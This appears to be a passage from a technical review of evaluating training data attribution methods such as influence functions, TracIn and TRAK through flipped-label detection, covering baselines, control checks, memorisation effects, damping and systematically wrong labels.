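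The logit margin compares the given label's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. It is a useful baseline because self-influence, unlike the loss, also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. Suppose the given label has a probability of 0.3. If one other class has the remaining 0.7, the squared residual $\lVert p - y \rVert^2$ is 0.98, but if nine classes share it equally, it is only 0.54. The loss is the same in both cases. Self-influence can therefore outperform the loss under pairflip noise just because it is higher when a single other class has most of the remaining probability. The margin also captures this effect, so if an attribution score outperforms the loss but only ties with the margin, the effect is enough to explain the score's advantage over the loss.

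Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, compared how well loss, gradient norm, self-influence and influence on the whole training set find correctly labelled exceptions to a shortcut in the data. If most seagulls appear by the sea, for example, a seagull in a desert is an exception. For each method, they selected as many examples as there were exceptions and averaged the precision over three runs. The precision of self-influence was mostly below 25%. If 1% of a dataset consists of exceptions, a precision of 20% is 20 times the chance level, but four out of five selected examples are not exceptions. A flipped-label test could use the same set of comparisons, although this experiment didn't measure how well the methods detect flipped labels.

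### Averages over training and held-out predictions

TracIn combines several checkpoints, so a fair baseline should too. Otherwise, TracIn may outperform the baseline only because it includes checkpoints from before the model fitted the wrong labels.

The benchmark by Pickler and colleagues provides strong baselines of this kind. It compares 25 detectors in 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tabular data. All the detectors work from the model's outputs and none estimates the effect of a training example. The method that Pickler and colleagues recommend averages the predicted probabilities over all $E$ training epochs and then takes the margin:

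$$\bar p_{ik} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{t=1}^{E} p_{ik}^{(t)}, \qquad \text{score}_i = \max_{k \neq y_i} \log \bar p_{ik} - \log \bar p_{iy_i}.$$

Here $p_{ik}^{(t)}$ is the probability of class $k$ for example $i$ in epoch $t$, and $y_i$ is the given label. The score is high when another class was more probable than the given label over most of training.

The table shows the share of wrong labels missed after checking as many examples as there were wrong labels. "Held-out margin" comes from models that did not train on the example being scored.

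| Dataset and errors | Final margin | Held-out margin | Margin of average probabilities | Lowest of all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 9.4% | 10.9% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | 11.7% | 29.1% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 15.8% | 18.0% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pairflip | 29.6% | 47.3% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% human | 33.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
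| Clothing1M, 38% real | 30.5% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, 19% real | 46.2% | 47.2% | 35.1% | 33.1% |
| Human Activity, 20% uniform | 31.8% | 25.7% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Sensorless Drive, 20% uniform | 0.6% | 19.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Averaging the probabilities improved on the final margin in every image setting, often by a lot. Across all 17 settings, it had the lowest miss rate outright in four, tied for the lowest in a fifth, and was close to the best in most of the others. Pickler and colleagues overstate this a little when they conclude that the method gives the best results in most scenarios, but it is still a good default baseline. The benchmark includes no attribution methods, so it can't show whether they would beat this baseline, but it does show that comparing them with the final loss alone is too easy a test.

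Held-out predictions are a useful control because they come from a model that the example cannot have affected. The experimenter splits the training set into, say, five parts, trains five models that each leave out one part, and scores each example with the model trained without it. If this baseline finds the flipped labels as well as an attribution method does, finding them did not require measuring each example's effect on the model.

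An example's held-out loss is also closely related to its leave-one-out effect on itself, which is the example's loss when the model is trained without it minus its loss when the model is trained on all the data. The held-out loss approximates the first term, although each model leaves out many examples instead of one. If the model trained on all the data fits every label almost perfectly, the second term is close to zero for all examples, so even the exact leave-one-out effect ranks them in almost the same order as the held-out loss.

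In most settings, held-out predictions did worse than predictions from a model trained on all the data. Pickler and colleagues suggest that this is because each held-out model trains on less data, and because the models may differ in confidence, which distorts a combined ranking. Held-out predictions did help the final margin on three tabular datasets (including Human Activity) where the network had memorised many wrong labels. This control requires several training runs, so it is most worthwhile when training accuracy on the flipped examples is high.

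### Similar inputs with different labels

A nearest-neighbour vote compares each training example with the examples most similar to it and counts how many carry a different label. It measures similarity using features from a network trained on other data, so it needs no model trained on the corrupted labels. If an attribution method ties with this baseline, similarity between inputs is enough to find the flips as well as the method does.

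SimiFeat performed best overall among the four label-error detectors that Goswami and colleagues tested in 2,400 experiments. With uniform flips, it had the highest weighted F1 on 9 of 16 datasets. But a detector that flags no examples would average a weighted F1 of 75.8 out of 100 across the benchmark's nonzero noise rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. SimiFeat's 76.7 on CIFAR-10 is barely higher, while its 85.2 on a mushroom dataset is more convincing. AUM, a detector that averages the margin over training, scored between 75.6 and 76.0 on 11 of the 16 datasets, about the same as flagging nothing.

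Brophy and colleagues also included a similarity score, TreeSim. It scores a training example high if the example falls in the same branches as a trusted example and has the same label, and low if the labels differ. BoostIn and LeafInfSP found more of the wrong labels than TreeSim, but test accuracy tended to improve more when the experimenters corrected the labels TreeSim had found and retrained. TreeSim uses trees trained on the corrupted labels, so it tests a weaker claim than SimiFeat does.

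### The same method on an untrained network

Running the method on an untrained network with random parameters shows how much of the method's AUC-ROC comes from the inputs, the labels and the architecture alone. No training example has affected this network, so the attribution scores can't measure an effect of training, though they may still be informative about the data.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tested flipped-label detection, among other tasks, on models with random parameters. It flipped 10% of the labels in datasets of 1,000 examples and ranked the examples by self-influence. The models were logistic regression and a three-layer network for MNIST, and a ResNet-9 for telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all had AUC-ROCs above 0.5. TRAK had the highest, and it improved when averaged over more random networks.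 Representer points, which scores training examples through the last layer, stayed close to chance.

In two other tests, scores from untrained networks also helped predict the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data and identified training examples whose removal changed a prediction. Another experiment used GPT-2 before fine-tuning, which is a weaker control because the model had already learned from other text. Its scores predicted the outputs of retrained models slightly better than the fine-tuned model's scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.182 compared with 0.161.

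The study presents these findings as a way to save computation. They are also a reason to be cautious about the flipped-label test, because a method can score an AUC-ROC above 0.5 when there is no effect to attribute.

TracIn's result is hard to explain. The study computed TracIn from a single checkpoint with random parameters, so each example's self-influence depended only on those parameters and the example's own input and label, not on the labels of similar examples. One random network can favour the correct labels by chance, but the AUC-ROC should average 0.5 over many random networks, as long as the starting parameters favour no class. With 100 flips, chance alone gives a standard error of 0.03, and differences between random networks add to that.

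TRAK is more likely to pick up a real signal on the ten digit classes because it compares each example's gradient with those of all the others, and these gradients depend on the labels. An image whose label differs from those of similar images can stand out, much as it does in a nearest-neighbour vote. To separate this signal from chance, the experimenter should repeat the control on ten or more random networks and compare the average with the result after training.

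### Two checks on the test itself

Shuffling the corruption mask should bring the AUC-ROC to 0.5. The experimenter keeps the number of flips the same but assigns them to random examples. For $m$ flipped and $c$ clean examples, and scores without ties, the standard error of a single shuffle is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m + c + 1}{12\,m\,c}},$$

which is 0.014 for 500 flips and 4,500 clean examples. The average over 1,000 shuffles should be very close to 0.5, and a persistent difference points to an error in the grading code.

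It is best to rerun the scoring code with a shuffled copy of the mask that marks the flipped labels in place of the real one. If the new scores predict the shuffled mask, the code has been reading it. Shuffling the mask within each class shows how much of the AUC-ROC comes from differences between classes. If the experimenter flipped more cats than dogs and cats score higher in general, the AUC-ROC will stay above 0.5 after this shuffle. That excess doesn't measure how well the scores find flips within a class.

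Scores computed before any labels are flipped should not predict which examples will be flipped at random. To check this, the experimenter trains on the original labels, computes the scores, randomly selects the examples to flip, and measures how well the scores predict that selection. The AUC-ROC should be about 0.5. A clear departure from 0.5 means that the selection was not random or that the scores were mistakenly computed from the corrupted data. Reusing one random seed for several steps can also link the selection to the order of the data.

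If the experimenter deliberately flipped some classes more than others, this check should be run within each class, where the old scores should predict the mask no better than chance. If they do better than chance, that is a reason to draw a new mask and start again.

### How to read a result

The main result should be the gain over the best low-compute baseline. Suppose the AUC-ROC is 0.950 for self-influence, 0.945 for the final loss and 0.955 for the margin of average probabilities. Self-influence then beats random order by 0.45 and the loss by 0.005, but scores 0.005 below the margin. This experiment gives no evidence of attribution skill, although 0.950 looks impressive by itself.

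Reasonable baselines are the final loss, the loss averaged over the checkpoints used for attribution, the margin of average probabilities, the gradient norm and a nearest-neighbour vote. All but the last come from the training run that the attribution method already needs. Each baseline should use the same models and masks as the attribution score, and a paired bootstrap gives the uncertainty of the difference between the baseline and the attribution score. Choosing the best baseline on the same mask used to measure the gain slightly favours the baselines. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the baseline on one mask and measuring the gain on others.

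The baselines should also have the same information as the attribution score. If the score uses trusted examples, one baseline should use them as well, for instance by letting only trusted neighbours vote.

If an attribution method finds flipped labels only as well as ranking examples by their loss does, that is no evidence that it attributes accurately, because a score that only measures how poorly the model fits each example would give the same result. The tie is no evidence against the method either. In the "sextant" example, the influence function estimated the leave-one-out effects well and still ranked a clean email above a flipped one.

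## Why detection fails in networks that memorise wrong labels

A large neural network trained for long enough usually fits flipped labels almost as closely as clean ones. Memorised flips have small losses and gradients, so an attribution score computed from the final model can miss many of them. Self-influence and the training-loss baseline tend to fail together because both depend on how badly the model fits the given label.

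### How a flipped example loses its high score

In the last layer, self-influence at one checkpoint is the squared residual times the squared length of the features. With two classes, the squared residual is $2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's given label.

| Example | Probability of the given label | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped email, not yet fitted | 0.05 | 1.805 |
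| Clean email | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| The same flipped email, memorised | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

If the features have equal length, the flipped email's score starts at 361 times the clean email's and ends at 1/25 of it.

Early in training, the network learns patterns that many examples share. These patterns contradict the flipped labels, so the flipped examples keep large residuals while the clean examples' residuals shrink. At a 10% noise rate and with the values in the table, the flipped examples soon make up about 98% of the total squared residual. Further training therefore mostly fits the flipped examples, and a network with enough parameters succeeds in fitting them. By the end, both groups have residuals near zero, and the ranking of examples depends on small differences, such as the length of the features or how unusual a clean example is.

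The true effect of the flipped email stays large. If the experimenter deletes it and retrains, the filter again gives its false label a probability of about 0.05, and the loss on it rises from 0.01 to 3.0. Deleting the clean email still changes little, so exact leave-one-out retraining would still rank the flipped email far above it. The gradient only measures how steep the loss is at the final parameters, where the loss on a memorised example is almost flat. The reason to expect a high score still holds, but the score no longer reflects the effect of removing the email.

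### When the inverse Hessian restores the order

The influence function can partly undo the shrinkage of the gradient because it divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, which also shrinks. In logistic regression, an example adds $p(1-p)/n$ to the curvature along each feature it uses, if that feature has a value of 1. The score can be large if the curvature is even smaller than the gradient.

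Suppose a training set has 10,000 emails and the model has one weight per word. The flipped email contains a word that occurs nowhere else, and the model has used that word to raise the probability of the false label to 0.99. The clean email consists of a word that it shares with 999 others, all with a label probability of 0.95. With damping $\lambda$, the self-influence scores are

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.0099/10{,}000 + \lambda} \;\;\text{(flipped)}, \qquad \frac{0.05^2}{1{,}000 \times 0.0475/10{,}000 + \lambda} \;\;\text{(clean)}.$$

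| Damping $\lambda$ | Flipped email | Clean email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 0.53 | 192 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Without damping, the flipped email ranks far above the clean one. The order reverses at a damping of about 0.0002, and with very heavy damping the ratio of the flipped email's score to the clean one's approaches 0.04, which is the ratio of their squared gradients. This happens because damping sets a minimum curvature, and the direction specific to the flipped email has almost none without it.

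Even the undamped score, which ranks the two emails correctly, underestimates the flipped email's effect by a factor of about 68. Dividing 101 by 10,000 gives an estimated leave-one-out effect of 0.010. Without the email, its word would have no weight, so the probability would fall to 0.5 and the loss would rise by 0.68.

The order therefore recovers only if the model has fitted the flipped label along directions that few other examples share, and the damping is small compared with the curvature in those directions. A damping value that works early in training can be too large later, because $p(1-p)$ falls for every example as the network becomes more confident.

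Results in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* fit this account. They concern clean-set influence, which memorisation also harms because the product of two gradients contains the training example's residual. GradSim and LiSSA both use the final model, but LiSSA adds an approximate inverse Hessian with a damping of 0.05. The table shows their AUPRC for trusted loss, where chance is 0.20.

| Network | Training epochs | GradSim | LiSSA |
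|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40 | 0.401 | 0.535 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.306 | 0.409 |
| VGG-19 | 100 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| MobileNetV2 | 100 | 0.236 | 0.237 |

On VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, LiSSA, which uses the inverse Hessian, and GradSim, which does not, nearly tied for all three target quantities. If damping dominates the Hessian, the inverse becomes a multiple of the identity matrix, and LiSSA ranks examples exactly as GradSim does. This is the most likely explanation, although the architectures and learning rates also differed.

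Damping is usually necessary in a neural network because the Hessian has directions with zero or negative curvature. Wang and colleagues found that as damping increases, the accuracy of attribution scores often rises to a single peak and then falls, so too little damping can do as much harm as too much. The damping value that gives the most accurate scores need not be the best one for finding memorised flips.

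An inverse matrix also helped in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), which used only the final checkpoint to find corrupted ImageNet labels. Before any learned weighting, TRAK, which includes an inverse matrix built from the training gradients, had an AUC-ROC of 0.597 on ResNet-18, against 0.544 for TracIn. Neither was much better than chance (0.5). On the transformer ViT-B/16, TRAK scored 0.801 and TracIn 0.713. Tuning may explain part of TRAK's lead, because the study tried five regularisation values for it, from 0.005 to 50, and TracIn has no such setting.

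### TracIn's 2020 experiments

Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 how much checkpoints from earlier in training can help to find flipped labels. They trained ResNet-56, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to the highest-scoring wrong class. The network reached 99.6% training accuracy on the corrupted labels, so it had memorised nearly all the flips. Their method, TracIn, used last-layer gradients at nine checkpoints, from epoch 30 to epoch 270.

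"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" compared TracIn with two methods that use only the model from the end of training. The first was the influence function for the last layer, with the inverse Hessian computed directly. The second was representer points, which refits the last layer with extra regularisation and scores each training example by its weight in the refitted layer. TracIn found more than 80% of the flipped labels in the first 20% of its ranking, while the other two methods each found less than 50% in the first 20% of theirs. A random order would find 20%. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods.

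TracIn may have done well because of the training schedule. It multiplies each checkpoint's contribution by the learning rate, which fell tenfold at epochs 90, 180 and 240. The checkpoints at epochs 30 and 60 therefore had 1,000 times the weight of the last one, and the network had probably not yet memorised many of the flipped labels at that point. Weighting all nine checkpoints equally gave similar results, which would also be expected if the late gradients were too small to matter.

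TracIn and the influence function differed in the checkpoints they used as well as in how they computed the score, so the experiment does not show that TracIn's formula is better. A fairer comparison would include the influence function computed at all nine checkpoints, TracIn computed at the last one alone, and the training loss averaged over all nine. If the averaged loss also found 80% of the flips, TracIn's advantage would come from the checkpoints.

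In their MNIST experiment, by contrast, the network did not memorise its training set. It had three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters. After 140 epochs, its accuracy was 89.94% on the corrupted training set and 89.95% on the test set, whereas a network that had memorised its labels would do much better on the training images than on new ones. A network trained on correct labels classifies about 97.5% of test images correctly. If this network fitted the same share of its clean labels, it fitted only about 22% of the flipped ones.

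TracIn also beat the other two methods on MNIST, so memorisation can't be the whole reason for its lead. The influence function now covered all the parameters, which made an exact inverse Hessian impractical. Pruthi and colleagues estimated the inverse with random projections, and report that the procedure sometimes failed to converge and gave noisy scores. Representer points still used only the last layer. The MNIST comparison therefore can't separate the effects of layer choice, checkpoints and numerical accuracy. A version of TracIn that followed every training step found the flipped labels slightly faster than the checkpoint version.

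### The 2024 forward-pass study

*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* reports a much worse failure of influence functions. Its experiment used a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had been assigned random classes. Finding 80% of the mislabelled images would have required inspecting about 75% of the data, or 1,500 images, in the order ranked by the influence function, compared with 80% in random order.

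The study's own method estimates how training on the target would change the loss on a training example, while the usual approach estimates how removing the training example would change the loss on the target. Starting from the trained model, the method takes a few gradient steps that raise the loss on the target set. A training example's score is its loss after these steps minus its loss before them. Scoring each example requires only forward passes, which compute the model's output and take less time and memory than computing gradients.

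For this test, the study used the training set as its own target and found more than 80% of the mislabelled images among the first 300. That would be impossible with 400 wrong labels, since 80% of 400 is 320. The figures are consistent if an image's random new label could be its original one, which would leave about 360 wrong labels. Then at least 288 of the 300 images had wrong labels, a precision of at least 96%.

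The study attributes the influence function's failure to the size of the gradients. It argues that when influence functions and TracIn are used for self-influence, both measure the magnitude of each example's gradient, and mislabelled examples can have smaller gradients than clean ones. This can happen when a network has memorised the wrong labels, and a network of this size can easily memorise 2,000 images. But if the flipped examples had consistently scored lowest, reversing the ranking would have found them quickly, and the study reports that the influence function needed 75% of the data in either direction. The scores of flipped and clean examples must therefore have overlapped heavily.

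Numerical error is another possible cause. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the same study used influence functions to find the training copy of a leaked test image. The method ranked the copy first for 30% of the test images with 100 steps of the inverse-Hessian approximation, 45% with 1,000 steps, and 0% with 10,000. The study suggests that the approximation often doesn't converge in large networks, so errors build up. A similar problem could have ruined the ranking of mislabelled images even if their gradients distinguished them from correctly labelled ones. Ranking the same images by gradient length, once from longest to shortest and once in reverse, would separate the two explanations, because it needs no inverse Hessian.

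### What newer experiments add

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the decline in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, a small vision transformer and ConvNeXt-T, for 40 epochs and kept copies after epochs 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. On the noisiest set of human labels in CIFAR-10N, where about 40% of labels are wrong, the final networks had fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. At that point, the loss, the gradient norm and single-checkpoint self-influence detected wrong labels with AUC-ROCs of only 0.73 to 0.76.

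These values are well above 0.5, so the wrong labels still scored somewhat higher than the right ones on average. Memorisation can push most flips below the clean examples in the ranking, as in the two-class results, but it can make a score nearly useless for finding flips without going that far. The predictions of these final networks disagreed with at most 1% of the wrong labels.

The direction of the final gradients still contained a strong signal. Li and colleagues took the absolute value of each gradient entry, divided by the total to remove the overall size, and compared the result with the average pattern of each class. A cat labelled "dog" activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, but its error signal is the one for the label "dog", so its pattern matches neither class well. This comparison had an AUC-ROC of 0.94 to 0.96 on the same final networks. It avoids the problem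 cosine similarity has with self-influence because it compares each example with class averages instead of with itself. The comparison detects wrong labels but does not estimate their effect on the model, so its success is not evidence for an attribution method.

The same experiments suggest that last-layer influence functions have an extra disadvantage. As the networks memorised a wrong label, they moved the image's final features away from its true class. In these features, the true class was the nearest class other than the labelled one for only 0% to 8% of the wrong labels. A memorised flip can then look like an ordinary member of its labelled class, with no direction unique to it for the inverse Hessian to amplify. This may have contributed to the influence function's weak result in the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiment.

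Bathula and Joshi (2026) report in *Fisher Rank Inflation* that the last layer's signal of wrong labels is strongest while a network is memorising them. They tracked the effective rank of the last-layer gradients, roughly the number of directions over which the gradients spread. It rose while the networks were memorising wrong labels and fell once the networks had fitted them. They then scored each example by how much removing it would lower the effective rank. When the rank peaked, 69% to 96% of the 100 highest-scoring examples had wrong labels, depending on the dataset and architecture, and the scores became less informative afterwards. These figures don't cover examples lower in the ranking.

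Some networks that memorise wrong labels still have larger gradients on the flipped examples than on clean ones. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) flipped 1% or 5% of the labels in four image datasets and trained pairs of convolutional networks to convergence. The networks in each pair differed only in whether they used batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network by their mean and spread across a batch of examples. Flipped examples had clearly larger gradient norms than clean ones in the networks with batch normalisation, but the two groups were harder to tell apart in the networks without it.

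Li and colleagues used networks without batch normalisation, which may be one reason their gradient norms did so poorly. But batch normalisation doesn't guarantee success, since influence functions also failed on ResNet-18 and ResNet-56, which normally include it. High training accuracy on the flipped examples is therefore a reason to check the scores at several points in training, but does not by itself prove that they have failed.

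### How to diagnose the problem

The experimenter can use the corruption mask for this diagnosis, provided it plays no part in choosing the settings of the method:

1. Save checkpoints from early in training to the end.
2. At each one, compute the loss and the attribution score of every example, along with the share of flips that the model predicts as labelled.
3. Plot the median loss and the median score separately for flipped and clean examples. Use a logarithmic scale, because the values can fall by a factor of several thousand.
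4. Plot the AUC-ROC of the score and of the loss at each checkpoint.

If memorisation is the cause, the median loss and score of the flipped examples fall towards those of the clean examples, and both AUC-ROCs decline as the network fits more of the flipped labels. If the loss still separates flipped from clean examples but the influence function doesn't, the more likely causes are the damping, the inverse-Hessian approximation or the choice of layers. Recomputing the score with several damping values, and without the Hessian, helps to distinguish these causes. If both AUC-ROCs are low from the first checkpoints, memorisation is probably not the cause, and the experimenter should check the flipping rule and the data.

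One more training run can confirm that the true effects are still large. The experimenter removes a small random group of flipped and clean examples, retrains, and measures the loss on the removed examples. If the loss rises sharply for the flipped examples and only slightly for the clean ones, the final-model scores missed a real difference.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to compute the score at an earlier checkpoint. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the loss at epoch 2 performed nearly as well as TracIn summed over all five checkpoints, and their direction-based method at epoch 2 matched or beat TracIn. Using an early checkpoint requires only storage if it was saved during training, but a full training run if it wasn't. If the checkpoint is too early, the network has not yet learned the clean patterns, and many clean examples also score high.

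The experimenter must choose the checkpoint without using the mask. The point where validation accuracy peaks is a reasonable choice, since it usually comes before the network has memorised most of the wrong labels. The peak in effective rank is another, and it can be computed from the gradients alone. However, an early checkpoint is a different model from the final one, so its scores give only indirect evidence about why the final spam filter discarded a message.

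Summing scores over checkpoints keeps the early signal while covering the whole run. Suppose that at three checkpoints with equal step sizes, the model gives a flipped example's label probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.99, and a clean example's label 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. The squared residuals add up to 2.53 for the flipped example and 0.21 for the clean one, so the flipped example scores 12 times as high even though it scores lower at the last checkpoint. Each checkpoint needs its own set of gradients, so using nine checkpoints takes nine times the computation of using one.

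In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, clean-set influence for the target logit on VGG-19 had an AUPRC of 0.216, barely above chance, when computed with the final model's gradients. The AUPRC was 0.801 when TracIn summed over checkpoints saved every 25 epochs. On ResNet-18 with trusted loss, however, summing lowered AUC-ROC from 0.653 to 0.501. Li and colleagues found that summed self-influence stayed strong in most settings, but its AUC-ROC fell to 0.84 on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform random noise.

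Ensembles take the most compute because they require several training runs, but averaging over them reduces the randomness in the scores. Panda and colleagues developed a method that accounts for differences between training runs, and found that its detection curve on MNIST was smoother than those of TracIn, TRAK and influence functions. However, if every network in the ensemble has memorised the same flipped labels, the residuals for those examples are near zero in each network, and so is their average.

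Training each network on a random half of the data avoids this, because about half of the networks are not trained on a given flipped example. With the two-class numbers, the flipped example's average squared residual is about 0.90, against 0.005 for the clean example. Ten such runs take about as much computation as five full ones. Nearly all of the recovered signal comes from networks that were not trained on the example, so it measures how poorly they predict the example's label and can't show that the method estimates the effect of training on it. Confident learning, which also relies on held-out predictions, needed four further trainings in the comparison by Li and colleagues. It reached an AUC-ROC similar to that of their direction-based method but took about 100 times as much computation.

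Experimenters testing attribution to the final model should report the final-checkpoint result even when it is poor. If they add earlier checkpoints, they should show both results, because a high AUC-ROC at epoch 2 is not evidence that the scores are right at epoch 40.

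## Why detection fails when errors follow a pattern or clean examples are unusual

Even a score that measures every leave-one-out effect exactly can fail the flipped-label test. A flipped example has little effect on the model when similar examples share its wrong label, and a clean example has a large effect when few others resemble it. An earlier checkpoint can recover effects that don't show up in the final gradients, but it can't help in these cases because the flipped example's effect really is small and the clean one's really is large.

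### Wrong labels that support one another

Random flips are isolated because, as *Integrated Influence* points out, they differ from one another in how their labels relate to their features.

If ten emails are so similar that the model can't tell them apart, it gives each label a probability equal to that label's share of the group. An email's leave-one-out residual is 1 minus the probability the model gives that email's label when trained without the email. If $k$ of the ten labels are flipped, the residual is $(10-k)/9$ for a flipped email and $k/9$ for a clean one.

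| Flipped labels in the group | Residual of a flipped email | Residual of a clean email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

Once more than half of the group is flipped, the ranking reverses. With eight flips, removing a flipped email lowers the probability of its label from 0.80 to 0.78 and raises its loss by 0.03. Removing a clean email lowers the probability of its label from 0.20 to 0.11 and raises its loss by 0.59. Exact retraining would therefore rank the two clean emails above all eight flipped ones, and the test would count this correct attribution as a failure.

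The AUC-ROC for the whole dataset can be high despite this reversal. Suppose a training set has 100 such groups, with eight flips in each of ten groups and none in the other 90. The emails in the 90 unaffected groups have residuals of zero, so the overall AUC-ROC is 0.98. Within the ten affected groups, it is 0, and the 20 highest-ranked emails in the dataset are all clean. If the experimenter instead flipped the same proportion of labels (8%) at random, fewer than one group in a thousand would have five or more flips.

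In one test of such errors, Myrtakis and colleagues added pictures from a single class of clothing to the MNIST digits and labeled all the clothing pictures with one randomly chosen digit. The added pictures made up 10% of the training set. The network learned to give them that label with 100% accuracy, and none of the four ways of combining TracIn scores separated them from the clean images, although a person looking through the images would have noticed the clothes at once.

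Errors in real datasets can also reinforce one another. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of a standard benchmark for sorting documents into 16 categories. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. They argue that automated detection fails because the errors are systematic, so models learn the wrong convention and predict it with high confidence. They also found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Near-copies with the same wrong label can reinforce one another like the ten emails.

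### Correct labels that look wrong

Suppose one of the ten emails has a different label from the other nine. The label may have been flipped, or the email may be a genuine order confirmation from a shop whose messages look like spam. The inputs and labels are the same in both cases, so the trained model and the leave-one-out effects are the same too. No attribution score can distinguish the two cases, but under the corruption mask, flagging the email is a success in the first case and a false alarm in the second.

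Several kinds of clean example get high self-influence:

- Rare examples, such as the "sextant" email, have few others like them to teach the model the same thing.
- Ambiguous examples resemble inputs with a different correct label. If five of ten near-identical emails are spam and five are not, every one of them has a leave-one-out residual of 0.56.
- Examples near the boundary between two classes, such as a handwritten 4 with an almost closed top, keep a large residual because the model gives both labels a substantial probability.

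Zhu and Cangelosi describe high self-influence as typical of both outliers and mislabelled examples. Clean examples can also harm predictions on other inputs. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, a network trained on the original MNIST labels misread a handwritten 4 as a 2. Of the ten training images that most influenced this prediction, six had raised its loss, and all six were 2s that looked like the misread 4.

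A small number of unusual clean examples can fill most of the top of the ranking. If 10% of the labels are flipped and 5% of the clean examples score above every flip, the AUC-ROC can still be 0.95. But those clean examples make up 4.5% of the training set, so only a tenth of the top 5% of the ranking are flips. The attribution may still be right, because these clean examples may have the largest effects on the model.

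Early checkpoints can make this problem worse by causing more false alarms from rare classes. Myrtakis and colleagues made one class rare in each of three tabular datasets by discarding many of its examples. The remaining examples of that class were correctly labeled but had higher self-influence, on average, than other clean examples. On one of the datasets, self-influence in the first epoch picked out all of the rare examples, whereas TracIn's sum over the whole run found almost none.

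### A study of labelling bias

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* tested label errors that all go in one direction, as they might if annotators consistently miss a disease. Its first experiment used only the 4s and 9s from MNIST, with 11,791 training images. The study relabelled a random 20% of the 9s, about 1,190 images, as 4s. It then trained a small convolutional network and averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network misclassified.

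Almost 90% of the flipped images scored above a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.40% of the unflipped ones. That is roughly 1,070 flipped images and 42 others, so about 96% of the images above the threshold had flipped labels.

The flips were one-directional but random within the class, and four out of five 9s kept their correct label. A flipped 9 therefore had many correctly labelled 9s around it to contradict its label. The result shows that influence functions can find errors that affect only one class, but not that they can find errors concentrated in a recognisable subgroup, such as 9s with a curved tail, where most of the similar images could also be mislabelled.

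The second experiment used CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. The study relabelled 20% of the X-rays that were positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as negative, and trained a ResNet-18. Flipped X-rays again tended to have higher scores than unflipped ones, but the scores of the two groups overlapped much more than in the first experiment. For one misclassified test X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels, and the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

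The study calls three flipped images out of ten significant because that is more than expected by chance, but the evidence is weak. If the two classes are about equal in size, 10% of the training images are flipped, and a random choice of ten would include three or more of them about 7% of the time.

The study suggests that the network may not have learned the complex structure of the X-rays, and that computing the Hessian for the last layer alone made the scores less reliable. Another possible cause is that some of the high-scoring "clean" X-rays had wrong labels from the start. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) note in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* that an automatic labeller made mistakes when extracting the CheXpert training labels from radiology reports.

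### Scores that reverse with the error rate

In October 2026, a result on complementary labels showed that a score can look almost perfect at one error rate and rank the errors last at another. A complementary label, such as "not a truck", names a class that an image does not belong to, which is often quicker to decide than the correct class. That label is wrong if the image shows a truck.

Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, studied what happens when researchers apply data valuation scores made for ordinary labels to complementary ones. The score they analysed finds the lowest total cost of matching the training set to a small trusted set, and rates each training example by its contribution to that cost. Part of the cost depends on labels, because it compares all the training images that carry a given label with the trusted images of each class.

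With ordinary labels, most training images labelled "truck" show trucks. With complementary labels, most show something else. Suppose there are $M$ equally common classes, a share $\eta$ of the labels wrongly name the true class, and the correct labels are spread evenly over the other classes. Trucks then make up a share $\eta$ of the images labelled "not a truck", and each other class makes up $(1-\eta)/(M-1)$. The difference is

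$$\eta - \frac{1-\eta}{M-1} = \frac{M\eta - 1}{M-1},$$

which is zero when $\eta = 1/M$. With ten classes, this gives three cases:

- At a 25% error rate, the group is 25% trucks and 8.3% of each other class. A truck with the wrong label matches the trusted trucks at a low cost, which gives it away.
- At 10%, the group has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, so the label tells the score nothing.
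- At 5%, trucks are the least common class in the group, at 5% compared with 10.6% for each other class. Wrongly labelled trucks now cost more to match than correctly labelled images, and the ranking reverses.

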